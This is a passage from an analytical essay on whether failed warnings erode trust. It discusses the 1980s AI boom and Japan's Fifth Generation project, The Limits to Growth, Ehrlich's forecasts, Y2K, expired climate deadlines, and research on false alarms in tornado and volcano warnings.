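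The manufacturers may never have been very enthusiastic. In *Report on FGCS Project*, one foreign evaluator could not tell from a distance whether anyone had tried hard enough to win the manufacturers' real support. Some executives in Tokyo still told *The New York Times* that such programmes could have valuable results without leading to useful products. The newspaper reported that the Fifth Generation had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

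### The warning that Japan would overtake America

Edward Feigenbaum, one of the two American evaluators, had helped make the project famous. He was a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He had spoken at the 1981 conference in Tokyo. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in computing.

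According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum argued that only massive public investment in expert systems could stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing, as it already had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. He also stood to gain, since he co-founded three companies during the expert-systems boom.

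In January 1983 the American government had not decided how to respond to the Japanese project. At a White House committee meeting on supercomputers, members' opinions "differed dramatically", according to an Intelligence Community Staff memo, whose author saw no strong commitment to a concentrated response. Later that year DARPA, the Pentagon research agency previously called ARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress direct military uses for AI, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case.

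Haigh thinks fear of Japan led to the public funding, and *The New York Times* wrote that the Defense Department acted partly to meet the Japanese challenge. Feigenbaum's campaign probably helped. But the Pentagon had funded AI since the 1960s and had its own reasons for wanting driverless vehicles, so it isn't clear how much smaller the programme would have been without him.

American companies responded too, by forming a research consortium in Texas. It backed Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people use to understand a sentence or a newspaper story. Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc never reached that point. In 1994, as the consortium began to break up, the project moved to a private company.

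The 1981 conference alarmed European governments without any prompting from Feigenbaum. Treleaven traces the European Commission's ESPRIT research programme and Britain's Alvey programme to it. The visiting government delegations concluded that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products.

Feigenbaum's warning about the Fifth Generation was a false alarm. Japan did not take the lead, and its project's troubles began at home, with a shortage of useful applications and a programming language outside the mainstream. Feigenbaum could say that his warning had worked, because governments had made the public investment he asked for, but nothing that DARPA or the Texas consortium built caused either problem.

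Some of the spending was still worthwhile. Treleaven credits ESPRIT and similar programmes with bringing together European companies and universities that had barely been in contact. By 1992 his university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. DARPA's money also advanced speech recognition, and later engineers built on the self-driving vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon University.

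Feigenbaum kept his standing. In March 1992, the month the project's ten years ended, he led an American panel to 19 sites in Japan. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon agency that had run Strategic Computing sponsored the study, published as *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993). He presented its findings to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 1994, according to the Stanford University News Service. That year he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Raj Reddy.

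Feigenbaum still won the Turing Award, so a failed warning doesn't have to damage an eminent person's career. But the prize committee was judging his technical work, which included programs that identified chemical compounds and diagnosed blood infections, and not his forecast. Members of Congress who had voted for Strategic Computing might have judged him more harshly, and a less distinguished person might have found it harder to get a hearing. The way Congress treated the next warning about a foreign rival would help show whether this false alarm weakened later warnings.

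It may also matter that the Japanese project's failure was good news for Americans. They had feared losing an industry and then kept it, so they may have felt mostly relief, with less to resent than people who lose money on a promise.

### McDermott's worst case

A second warning from these years was much more accurate. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale told AI researchers that expectations were too high and described a worst case for "five years from now", which he called unlikely. The table compares that worst case with what happened, mostly according to Haigh.

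| McDermott's worst case for about 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards high-speed numerical work |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government gets out of computing | The project ran until 1993, and the government funded a successor |
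| Every start-up fails and large companies lose interest | The expert-systems industry collapsed, although some large companies kept their systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | DARPA's work on speech recognition went well |
| Researchers rename their projects | Neural-network researchers worked under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition |

Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described" is too strong, since McDermott was wrong about Japan. The change of names may not have been an escape from a bad reputation either, because according to Haigh, researchers had redefined AI around rules and symbols, which excluded neural networks. But McDermott named the right programme and the right vehicle, and he saw that the start-ups were in danger at a time when, as one founder remembered, a new expert-systems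 company seemed to appear every week.

He described a worst case and gave no probability beyond "unlikely", so nobody can say how well calibrated he was. His warning also shows that a correct prediction can have little effect, because the boom continued even though the researchers in his audience had heard about the danger five years ahead.

### Why the money went

Expert systems were the main commercial product of the boom. The most famous was XCON, which DEC, a large American computer maker, used to check customers' orders and work out which parts each computer needed. Its first version contained 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Feigenbaum argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

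Other companies bought the software to replace experts and found that they had to hire specialists to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $200,000 a year, a deliberately high figure invented for illustration, the total would be just under $12 million, and DEC's savings would still have been well above that. At that rate, a company saving $5 million a year would have lost money with a team half that size. The AI boom also made maintenance more expensive by driving up the wages of anyone who knew about AI.

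Some Japanese companies had better results. Feigenbaum said in 1994 that one of them, Sekisui, estimated it was saving about $8 million a year. He saw few barriers to the technology in Japan. Yamadori was less hopeful, noting that trials of expert systems had become popular in Japanese companies but that AI was unlikely to spread further until there were established methods for developing it.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers built impressive prototypes of both in the 1970s and 1980s, and start-ups with university connections sold them. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. This single comparison suggests, but can't prove, that customers will forgive early boasting if the product turns out to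 be useful.

Weak results and budget cuts both contributed to DARPA's decision to drop the vehicle. Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. Apart from speech recognition, most of the projects disappointed. Cuts under President Reagan also forced the agency to scale back. Haigh gives no figures that would separate the two causes, but the cuts partly explain why DARPA had to drop something, and it chose the vehicle partly because of the poor results.

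Missed deadlines explain much less of the collapse. The best-documented deadline of the period, the end of the Japanese project's ten years, came in March 1992, after DARPA had abandoned its vehicle and the market for expert systems was already in trouble. Exaggerated promises probably did contribute, because they led companies to buy systems that they could not maintain. But those companies could see the cost of maintenance in their own accounts without waiting for a deadline to pass.

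The AI winter that followed was long. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak. After 1994, sixteen Turing Award committees in a row gave the prize to other fields. Haigh infers that the committees saw no advances in AI to match those in areas such as databases and cryptography, so their choices aren't clear evidence that researchers suffered because of other people's promises.

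Universities kept teaching AI during the AI winter. In 1991, the main American computing societies published a model curriculum that listed AI and robotics among ten areas every computer science student should study, although it gave them only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

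## Later warnings after The Limits to Growth, Y2K and climate deadlines

The failures of the 1980s were mostly broken promises. As examples of failed warnings, critics often cite *The Limits to Growth*, the Y2K computer bug, and the dates by which campaigners said the world had to deal with climate change. There is plenty of evidence that opponents cite these cases, but little evidence that doing so changed many listeners' minds.

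### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows and three colleagues at MIT built a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, and published the results in 1972. In their standard run, which assumed no major changes in policy, population and industry grew into the 21st century and collapsed before 2100 as resources ran short. With more resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The model world avoided collapse if people stopped population and industrial growth early enough. The team expected the world to reach its limits within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged, which gives a deadline of 2072.

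The dates that critics cite come from a table of minerals elsewhere in the book. Jancovici explains in *The limits to growth* that the oil reserves known in 1970 would last about 30 years at that year's rate of consumption. The table also showed that they would last only about 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9% a year. A third column assumed five times the known reserves, which would last 50 years.

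In 1989 Ronald Bailey, the science editor of *Forbes*, presented the middle column as the book's predictions that gold would run out by 1981, oil by 1992, and mercury, tin and zinc in between. He repeated this reading in a 1993 book. Resilience's *Cassandra's curse* traces it to economists who attacked the book in *The New York Times* in 1972. In France, according to Jancovici, people more often say that the book predicted the end of oil in 2000, which is the no-growth figure counted from 1970.

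Meadows and her colleagues had not predicted either date, although a casual reader of the table could easily have expected oil to run short by the 1990s. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits to Constraint*, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg makes a better objection, that the team overlooked people's ability to discover and invent. Mercury was on the list of dwindling resources, but manufacturers found better materials for thermometers and batteries, and the world now hardly uses it.

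In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the scenarios with thirty years of data and found that the data had followed the standard run closely. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that newer data best fitted two other scenarios, one with more resources and one with faster technological progress. But population and industry were still growing in all of these scenarios for most of the years they compared, so a good match is weak evidence of whether the collapse will come.

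*The Limits to Growth* lost credibility mainly among economists and newspaper commentators, and has never fully recovered it. IICEC (2020), an energy centre at a Turkish university, still wrote nearly fifty years later that apocalyptic resource forecasts had "virtually all failed", while their supporters admitted only to bad timing. But the economists in *The New York Times* had rejected the book before any of the dates passed, so the failed predictions strengthened the case for a view they already held.

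Critics also used the book to cast doubt on other warnings. Meadows complained that they quoted its supposed failures to show that "other scary forecasts won't come true either". Some readers may have accepted this argument. One early admirer came to distrust the book, saying that it had ignored technology and that its sponsor, the Club of Rome, looked more ridiculous as the years passed. A missed date is supposed to cause this kind of change, but this is only one person's recollection.

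### Ehrlich's famines and the metals bet

Unlike the MIT team, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich gave an early date for disaster. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. Ehrlich could not easily say that better farming had prevented the harm, because he had already ruled out a rescue.

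In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought resources were becoming more plentiful, challenged pessimists to bet on prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, taking $200 worth of each at 1980 prices. According to The San Diego Union-Tribune, Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. All five metals fell in price in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the $1,000 basket had lost about 58% of its real value.

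Ehrlich did not accept that this proved anything. In a column about the bet, Meadows quotes his reply that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Ehrlich had a point that the bet was a poor test, though his forecasts were still wrong. Economists who reran it over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that he would have won more often than not. Metal prices over one decade depend heavily on booms and recessions, so the famine forecast is a much more serious miss than the lost bet.

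The bet brought Simon publicity, but according to a passage reproduced in Stafforini's *Paul Ehrlich*, most of it came from editorials that conceded this bet and asked for another on a more meaningful measure. *Truth Serum* recounts that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered a long list of new bets in 1995. Simon refused them all, saying that they did not measure human welfare. He compared them to betting on the condition of an Olympic track instead of on how fast the athletes would run.

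Ehrlich became free-market writers' standard example of a failed prophet, and he still is, but he kept his reputation among environmentalists for decades. This annoyed the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that gives an annual award in Simon's honour. CEI's *Betting on the Future* notes that environmentalists went on treating Ehrlich as an elder statesman.

Lomborg is a rare example of someone who changed sides. He has written that he and his students set out to refute Simon in 1997 and found that Simon was mostly right. He attributes his change of mind to the statistics they checked on food, pollution and resources, which covered far more than the bet. A missed date may make a listener curious enough to look at such figures, but Lomborg's interest began with an interview in which Simon challenged readers to check them.

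### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To find the age of someone born in 1965, a program in 1999 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Nobody knew how many systems would fail when this happened, or what else would fail as a result.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, failing water supplies, bank records vanishing overnight and aircraft failing in flight. Woudhuysen (1999), in *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics*, mocked Edward Yardeni, an investment bank's chief economist, for making a living from such forecasts. Yardeni had put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Because the predicted date was fixed, everyone learned the result within a day.

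Some systems did fail. Card machines in British shops stopped working in the last days of December because they checked dates a few days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The US military temporarily lost the use of data from some spy satellites. But electricity supplies and air travel continued, and no recession followed that winter.

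Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for Y2K. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judges most of this spending unproductive or at least misdirected. But in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, Paddy Tipping, who spent New Year's Eve in the Cabinet Office, calls the preparations "a job well done", and British Telecom says some of its telephone exchanges would have crashed without them. The software engineer Anthony Finkelstein compares this reasoning to that of a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street who points out that no customer has been hurt.

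Finkelstein's joke is fair if the quiet night is the only evidence. British Telecom's claim is better evidence because it concerns particular equipment, and places that made fewer repairs are an even better test. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than Britain or the United States, but they also had few serious failures. The comparison is imperfect because some of these places depended less on computers and could use software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. It still suggests that repairs prevented many ordinary breakdowns and that the predictions of social collapse were exaggerated.

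Writers began using the result against other warnings almost at once. In a newspaper column of 16 January 2000, Wood (2000) advised readers worried by experts' predictions to remember the catastrophes the bug was supposed to cause. Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* set Y2K beside decades of environmental "horror stories" and remarked that this panic, unlike the others, had come with a deadline. The reputation persisted fifteen years later, when Chatham House's *2000s* (2015) acknowledged that the scare "may have felt like a con", although it credited the work with refocusing IT in Britain.

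Phillimore and Davison drew the opposite lesson in *A precautionary tale*. They treated Y2K as a case where governments and companies acted before they were certain of the danger, something those same bodies routinely refused to do about global warming. They wanted environmentalists to learn from Y2K.

If Y2K had made Americans more sceptical of environmental warnings generally, worry about global warming should have fallen soon afterwards. Gallup (2025) polls found that 28% of Americans worried about it "a great deal" in March 1999 and 34% that April. The share was 40% in April 2000, three months after the quiet New Year, and back to 33% by March 2001. Many things affect these answers, and the poll did not mention Y2K, so there could still have been a small effect. But there is no sign of the large and immediate spillover the columnists hoped for. The people who lost credibility were mainly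 the consultants and forecasters who had predicted disaster, and the public had little further need of their advice.

### Climate dates that have passed

Climate campaigners have named many dates over a longer period, which gives audiences more chances to notice a pattern. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 (61%) had passed uneventfully. Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles appear among the forecasters who repeatedly gave new dates when the old ones expired.

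About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that left out the uncertainty also tended to appear in more online search results. The public may therefore judge climate scientists partly by predictions that more careful scientists would not have made.

Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts made before 2000 were for an average of 22 years ahead and later ones for 21, and they concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. Their own figures suggest that the later forecasts varied more than this implies. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts dated from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired by the end of 2020. More than half of the later forecasts were therefore for less than about 20 years ahead, and a smaller number with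 distant dates must have raised the average.

The 61% also isn't a reliable failure rate for climate forecasts in general, because it comes from a collection of alarming predictions, which get into the news and are easier to find later. Rode and Fischbeck make a narrower claim, that repeated failures can undermine trust in the underlying science. Fischbeck says that after seeing many failures in a row, he might not take the next forecast seriously. This is plausible, but they counted forecasts and search results and didn't measure whether listeners had lost trust. They advise scientists to make smaller, short-term predictions first, so that people can see how accurate they are.

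Some expired dates were deadlines for action, which are easy to mistake for predicted dates of disaster. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at a 2017 essay in *Nature*, "Three years to safeguard our climate". Its seven signatories said that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable. Nothing dramatic happened when the three years ran out, but emissions reached new records after a dip in the pandemic, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The signatories look roughly right about the stricter Paris goal, which was to limit warming to 1.5°C.

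### The argument against deadlines

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Newspapers and activists turned this into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happened. Governments had agreed to prevent "dangerous" warming, which negotiators expressed as a temperature. Scientists then calculated how much carbon dioxide people could still emit before reaching that temperature, and how long that would take. This gave a range of 12 to 34 years, but the public heard only the shortest figure.

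Asayama and colleagues mainly worry that climate deadlines will lead people to dismiss later warnings, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Most harm from climate change is likely to be gradual and intermittent, but a countdown implies sudden disaster at the deadline. When the deadline passes and the world looks much as it did the day before, people may doubt the science as well as the slogan. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the 12-year claim publicly, because its silence looked like approval.

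They also thought deadlines could do harm even if nobody lost trust. A government under pressure might move the deadline by planning to exceed 1.5°C for a while and remove carbon dioxide later, or it might reflect sunlight away from the Earth to hold temperatures down while emissions continued. It might also use the emergency to justify more authoritarian rule, or pursue the target without considering whether its policies were fair. Countdowns mostly appeal to people who are already worried, while others find them alarmist.

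Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". Asayama and colleagues themselves accept that it may have created urgency, and the youth climate movement grew quickly after 2018. A deadline, like the Georgetown translators' promise, can attract attention at first and reduce trust later. Asayama and colleagues give no evidence of how large that loss of trust is, and nobody could have measured it yet because the 12 years do not end until 2030.

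### Trust in climate scientists

There are signs that trust fell over a shorter period. Pew Research Center's *Americans continue to have doubts about climate scientists' understanding of climate change* (2023) reports that the share of Americans who thought climate scientists understood "very well" whether the climate was changing fell from 37% in 2021 to 32% in 2023. *Temperature Check* (2023), from the Texas radio station KTRH, blamed "climate change hysteria".

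But Americans were losing trust in scientists of all kinds. Axios' *Distrust in scientists rises among both Republicans and Democrats* (2023) reports that the share with at least a fair amount of trust in scientists fell from 86% in 2019 to 73% in 2023, mostly after the first year of the pandemic. Climate deadlines probably did not cause this decline, and it did not clearly continue. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 25% thought climate scientists had too much influence on policy debates, compared with 26% in 2023 and 22% in 2021. About half still said they had too little.

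Gallup has a longer series, although its questions are about news coverage instead of scientists. The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | News exaggerates global warming | News underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 31% | 27% |
| 2006 | 30% | 38% |
| 2010 | 48% | 25% |
| 2015 | 42% | 35% |
| 2018 | 33% | 41% |
| 2021 | 38% | 39% |
| 2025 | 41% | 38% |
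| 2026 | 32% | 44% |

The share of people who see exaggeration was almost the same in 2026 as in 1997. If missed dates permanently reduced trust, that share should have risen with each one. It rose and fell in between, so missed dates could still have had temporary effects, but the largest rise has other likely causes.

In November 2009 someone released private emails between climate scientists, and opponents accused them of manipulating data. Investigations found nothing to support the accusations. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues found that trust in scientists fell significantly between surveys in 2008 and 2010, and examined the scandal's role. The recession may also have made climate change a lower priority for the public. Responses to a Gallup question on climate change did not return to about their 2008 level until 2016.

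The IPCC's mistaken projection that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035 was also in the news that winter. Critics attacked the error a quarter of a century before that date, so any loss of credibility did not come from a missed deadline. Few people followed the details of either story. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, only about a third of Americans in June 2010 remembered hearing about the emails, and 71% of those could not recall any details.

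Political party explains far more of the difference between listeners. In 2026, 71% of Republicans thought the news exaggerated global warming, compared with 3% of Democrats, although the same dates had passed for both. Republicans may have noticed the missed dates more, or had more reason to hold them against the scientists. If so, the missed dates strengthened an existing distrust and are unlikely to have created it.

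The pattern abroad is similar but weaker. In *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists*, Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general. The gap was larger among people on the political right, but in six countries people trusted climate scientists more than scientists in general. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that hostile politicians and misinformation funded by fossil fuel interests contributed to the gap. Their survey covers a single period, so it can't show whether trust had fallen.

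An experiment could isolate the effect of a forecaster's record. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American study, lists twenty short messages and conversations meant to raise trust in climate scientists. One is a news article explaining that old climate models predicted global warming remarkably well. None describes a deadline that passed without a disaster, so the study could show whether hearing about successful predictions raises trust, but not how much hearing about a failed one lowers it.

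## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next alarm

Weather warnings allow a more direct test of how failed predictions affect trust. Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers can ask people soon afterwards whether they took shelter. Psychologists can also create false alarms in a laboratory and control how many each volunteer receives.

Most laboratory experiments find some cry-wolf effect, but among studies of real storms, some find it and others don't. All of this research concerns dangers that arrive within seconds, hours or days, so only part of it applies to a forecast about technology ten years from now.

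### Laboratory experiments

In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he threatened volunteers with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later announced another. The second threat usually frightened them less. But people who are less afraid may still take an easy precaution, so a drop in fear doesn't show that they would ignore a warning.

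LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured decisions instead. Student volunteers at the University of Washington managed the roads of an imaginary town for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salt, or save it and risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. A computer advised most of them. In some groups it recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and in others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. At these prices the best rule is to salt at 20% or above.

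The table shows averages for these groups from LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that reports the experiment in more detail. The compliance score compares the students' decisions with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1.16 means the students who received advice matched it 16% more often.

| Lowest chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
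|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the advice more when false alarms were rarer, but trust differed by less than half a standard deviation between the groups with the most and the fewest. They followed the advice most when the false alarm rate was in the middle of the range, and less when the advice was to salt nearly every night or when it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Among students who saw only the advice, those with 60% false alarms did not differ significantly from those with 64% in trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms from 64% to 60%.

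LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Even this may slightly overstate their effect, because salting at a 10% chance of freezing wastes money, and students who ignored some of that advice may have been right to. The study also tested only false alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it offers little evidence about how people would react to the first false alarm from a source they had always found reliable.

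Machine operators hear alarms much more often than most people, because engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to pick out faulty products with the help of an alarm system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They set the difficulty so that a student working alone would do better than the 70% system and worse than the 90% one. Students with the 90% system relied on it too little, but they trusted it and relied on it more if they learned after every decision whether they had been right. The same feedback did not stop students with the 70% system from using it, although they should have ignored it.

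In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers watched short dashcam clips and looked for hazards. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard. A beep at about the moment the hazard appeared helped 46 drivers react faster, although a fifth of the clips in that part of the test had no beep. In the second experiment, half the clips were safe and some beeps were false. The beeps did not measurably help 48 drivers spot real hazards, whether 20% or 50% of the beeps were false.

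False alarms therefore seem to have done more harm than missing beeps. But hazards were also less common in the second experiment, which could have changed how the drivers watched. The drivers also found most hazards without help, so the beeps could not improve their accuracy much. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even when more than 20% of its warnings were false.

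### Tornado and hurricane warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning to tell people in a named area to take shelter at once. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area before the warning expires. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false alarm ratio, is about 75% nationally.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for other differences. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their data did not capture.

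Ripberger and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and tornadoes that came without a warning to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. This suggests that false alarms may lead some people to ignore later warnings, but it doesn't show how many, because people don't always do what they intend.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) is based on 804 telephone interviews about what people did during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings from 2008 to 2010. Households were called within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. In the regression, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action. If half the people in one county acted,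 about 45% would act in a similar county with the higher ratio. The same difference in ratio was associated with about 39% lower odds of taking shelter.

Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct statistical evidence that false alarms affect what people do, but they urged caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. The 17 events ranged from violent tornadoes to warnings with no tornado, and the regression did not control for storm strength. Each county's false-alarm ratio also included the year of the event, so a false alarm could raise the ratio and, on the same day, give residents less to shelter from. That would look like a cry-wolf effect even if nobody's trust had changed.

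Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people ignore later tornado warnings in the southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Their four online surveys in the summer of 2016 had 4,162 respondents. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. Respondents answered from memory, and some were probably recalling storms from long before.

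Dow and Cutter (1998) found no cry-wolf effect on hurricane evacuation, even though evacuating is a much greater burden than spending half an hour in a basement. According to LeClerc's summary of their work, residents objected less to false alarms than to official warnings that ignored their own circumstances. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again, according to a 1991 analysis. Other researchers have met residents who give earlier false alarms as a reason for staying, though the expense, the traffic or the risk of looters may also have influenced them.

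### Why the studies disagree

People greatly underestimate how many tornado warnings are false. Lim's respondents estimated on average that 39% of the warnings in their area were false, but the actual share in their counties averaged about 87%. Trainor's team asked people to rate how often false alarms happened on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 65% answered 1 or 2. In both studies, people's estimates were almost unrelated to the actual false alarm ratio where they lived.

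One reason is that the National Weather Service does not announce that a warning was false. Someone who hears a siren, sees hail and later reads about damage in the next town may well count the warning as correct. The public also uses the term differently. When Trainor's team asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of these thought forecasters had lied. About 7% thought of a siren test or a fault. A resident can therefore live through many official false alarms without feeling misled.

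Trainor's main result is puzzling because the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their own impression of the ratio did not. The effect could be real, since people can learn to ignore sirens without being able to say how often the sirens are wrong. Differences in storm strength could also have produced the result.

Lim's respondents were slightly more likely to have acted if they thought false alarms were common, and also more likely to have acted if they thought alerts were accurate. Someone who believes most alerts are false should rate them as inaccurate, yet the answers to these two questions were almost unrelated. Some people had probably guessed, and those who follow the weather closely may have given high answers to both. The answers are too inconsistent for the finding to show that false alarms do no harm.

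Other answers in the same surveys suggest that false alarms do have some of this effect. About 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 44% agreed that it would make them more critical. When people explained why they had not acted on a past warning, 868 chose an earlier experience that suggested they were not in danger, compared with 459 who said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Lim and colleagues' view that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown" is fair, but learning from experience to ignore a siren is very close to the cry-wolf effect.

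Chance alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between the two surveys. Given the margins of error, a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher would change the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise in Lim's figures, and would lower them by roughly 7% to 28% in Trainor's. The southeastern counties may have been past the point where more false alarms make a difference. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived where every recent tornado warning had been false, and people used to nine false warnings in ten may not notice when the tenth is false too. But the missing information about storm strength explains the disagreement at least as well, and it suggests that Trainor's estimate is too high.

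Overall, the evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings. The effect varies from place to place and may be close to zero in some. Simmons and Sutter's figures for deaths are the main reason to think it could be larger.

### False alarms and missed events

A forecaster can always reduce false alarms by warning less often, but will then miss more harmful events. US tornado forecasters now wait for stronger evidence before they warn, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in having fewer false alarms. However, his earlier paper with Sutter had concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other, because their effects were about equal. Lim and colleagues advise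 forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning.

A missed volcanic eruption can cost much more than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would have happened if officials had followed a computer model that estimates eruption risk from ground vibrations. For Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the paper assumes that each false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions is a catastrophe costing $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. Under these assumptions, following the model from 2010 to 2020 would have cut total losses by 36% compared with never acting.

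At Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the estimated saving was about 90%, even with 40 false alarms in roughly two years. But this estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that people would have obeyed every alert. After 40 closures without an eruption, officials might have hesitated to close the mountain again, and hikers might have ignored the closure. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that repeated alerts can make people less likely to comply, and suggest including changes in trust in future versions. Their figures leave this effect out, so they show that missed eruptions are expensive but not how many false alarms the public would tolerate.

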